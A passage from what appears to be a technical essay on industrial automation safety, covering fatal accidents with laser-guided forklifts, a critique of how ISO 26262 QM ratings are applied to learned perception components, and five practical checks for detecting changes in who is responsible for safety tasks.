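The third change happens when a site removes a driver and assigns his unwritten checks to nobody. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the closest documented case, a death at a water bottling plant in December 2015. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks of the plant's driverless forklifts. When a strip hung in the sensors' field, the truck stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the strip. Investigators believe that a dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull out a strip. With the strip gone, the truck resumed its task and the forks came down on him.

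The sensors were meant to stop the truck for obstacles in its path. In practice, the truck could also start moving when they detected nothing, whereas a driver would have first checked that nobody was under the forks. The truck navigated by lasers and reflectors, so the case is evidence about roles rather than about machine learning. The investigators' account is based on preliminary data. A learned system that decides when to restart could make the same mistake if its cameras do not cover the space under the forks.

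The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, after which someone had to reset the truck by hand. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin et al., 2019) repeats the investigators' advice to include such requirements in the company's written procedures and enforce them with training and spot checks. This advice is reasonable but weak, because it relies on every worker remembering the step at every nuisance alarm. A truck that needs a manual reset after every stop would protect a worker who forgets, if the person resetting it can see under the forks.

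In two other reported accidents, the victims were also people who looked after the equipment. In January 2013, according to WorkSafeBC's *Worker seriously injured when struck by automated forklift*, a man at a Canadian concrete plant went through an alarmed gate to straighten a tray, and an automated forklift hit him before he could leave. MHL News' *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise* reports that a worker who oversaw laser-guided vehicles at a Kraft warehouse in Illinois died after being found pinned between one of them and a rack. The cause was still under investigation at the time. Three cases cannot establish a rate, and Schoonover and colleagues note that injury records have no standard codes for robots. But these cases are a good reason to test a truck with people who reach into it, kneel beside it and clear its jams, as well as with people who walk past.

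### Components rated as having no safety requirement

The planner in design B would probably be labelled something like "not safety-related", and people may take that label as proof that the planner is harmless. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm argue against this reading for cars. They focus on perception components rated QM ("quality management"), the ISO 26262 rating for anything that needs no ASIL.

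The rating combines judgements of how severe the injury from a malfunction would be (S), how often the situation arises (E) and how well the driver could control it (C). Abbaspour and colleagues apply it to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component has to recognise whether the car is on a motorway. In their example, the car is on a similar road close by, the component misidentifies the road as the motorway, and the feature offers to take over. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object.

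They rate this S2 (severe injuries that people would probably survive), E2 (a low probability of exposure) and C2 (drivers can normally control the situation). The result is QM, which means that the component has no ASIL. They explain that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. But the component can still contribute to a serious crash, and ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with a severity and controllability above zero.

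The argument is sound, though it corrects a misreading of the standards more than it reveals a gap in them, since ISO 21448 already requires the assessment. The rating table also shows that a QM rating can go out of date without any change to the code, just as the role of a warning camera can, although Abbaspour and colleagues do not develop this point. The example is rated QM partly because exposure is low. If a carmaker sold the feature in a region where such roads run beside most motorways and exposure rose to E4, the rating would become ASIL B. If drivers instead trusted the feature so much that they could hardly react in time, C2 would become C3 and the rating would become ASIL A.

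Abbaspour and colleagues refer to case studies but work through only this one, a constructed scenario without crash or test data. They assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit instead of estimating it, so the paper cannot show how often QM components cause harm.

The paper's requirements also need more work. One requires the component to be right at least 99 percent of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, the component produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, and 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits therefore differ by a factor of 1,800, unless a long run of wrong outputs counts as one error. The paper also gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting that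 target would require that no more than one in 1,000 false classifications lead to such an event. The paper offers no evidence for that ratio, which depends largely on what drivers do.

### Checks that would reveal a change of role

A review held only when someone modifies the truck would miss most of these changes, because drivers' habits and staffing can change while the truck stays the same. Five checks would catch them earlier.

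1. For each learned component, engineers write down what prevents harm when its output is wrong. They ask again whenever the site changes the layout, speed, staffing or packaging. At the bottling plant, this question could have come up as soon as plastic strips began to stop the trucks regularly.
2. The truck records how long its scanner is muted and how fast it travels meanwhile. If it makes 12 deliveries an hour and each needs 15 seconds of muting, the share should be about 5 percent. A reading of 15 percent means that someone has extended the muted zone or that the truck is getting stuck.
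3. Engineers track the number of scanner stops per 100 hours. A rise after retraining suggests that the planner has become worse at avoiding people. A sudden fall deserves as much attention, since it may mean that someone has shrunk the scanner's field.
4. On a closed lane with a dummy behind the forklift, the site occasionally switches off the warning camera and counts how many drivers look before they reverse. Video samples from normal work are needed too, because drivers who know about a test will look more often.
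5. Before a driver leaves, someone goes through the forklift rule and a record of what drivers actually did over several weeks, and puts a name or a device next to every task. An empty space means that the task has no owner. The list also has to include clearing jams and removing plastic, which staff will go on doing around a truck that no longer has anyone watching out for them.
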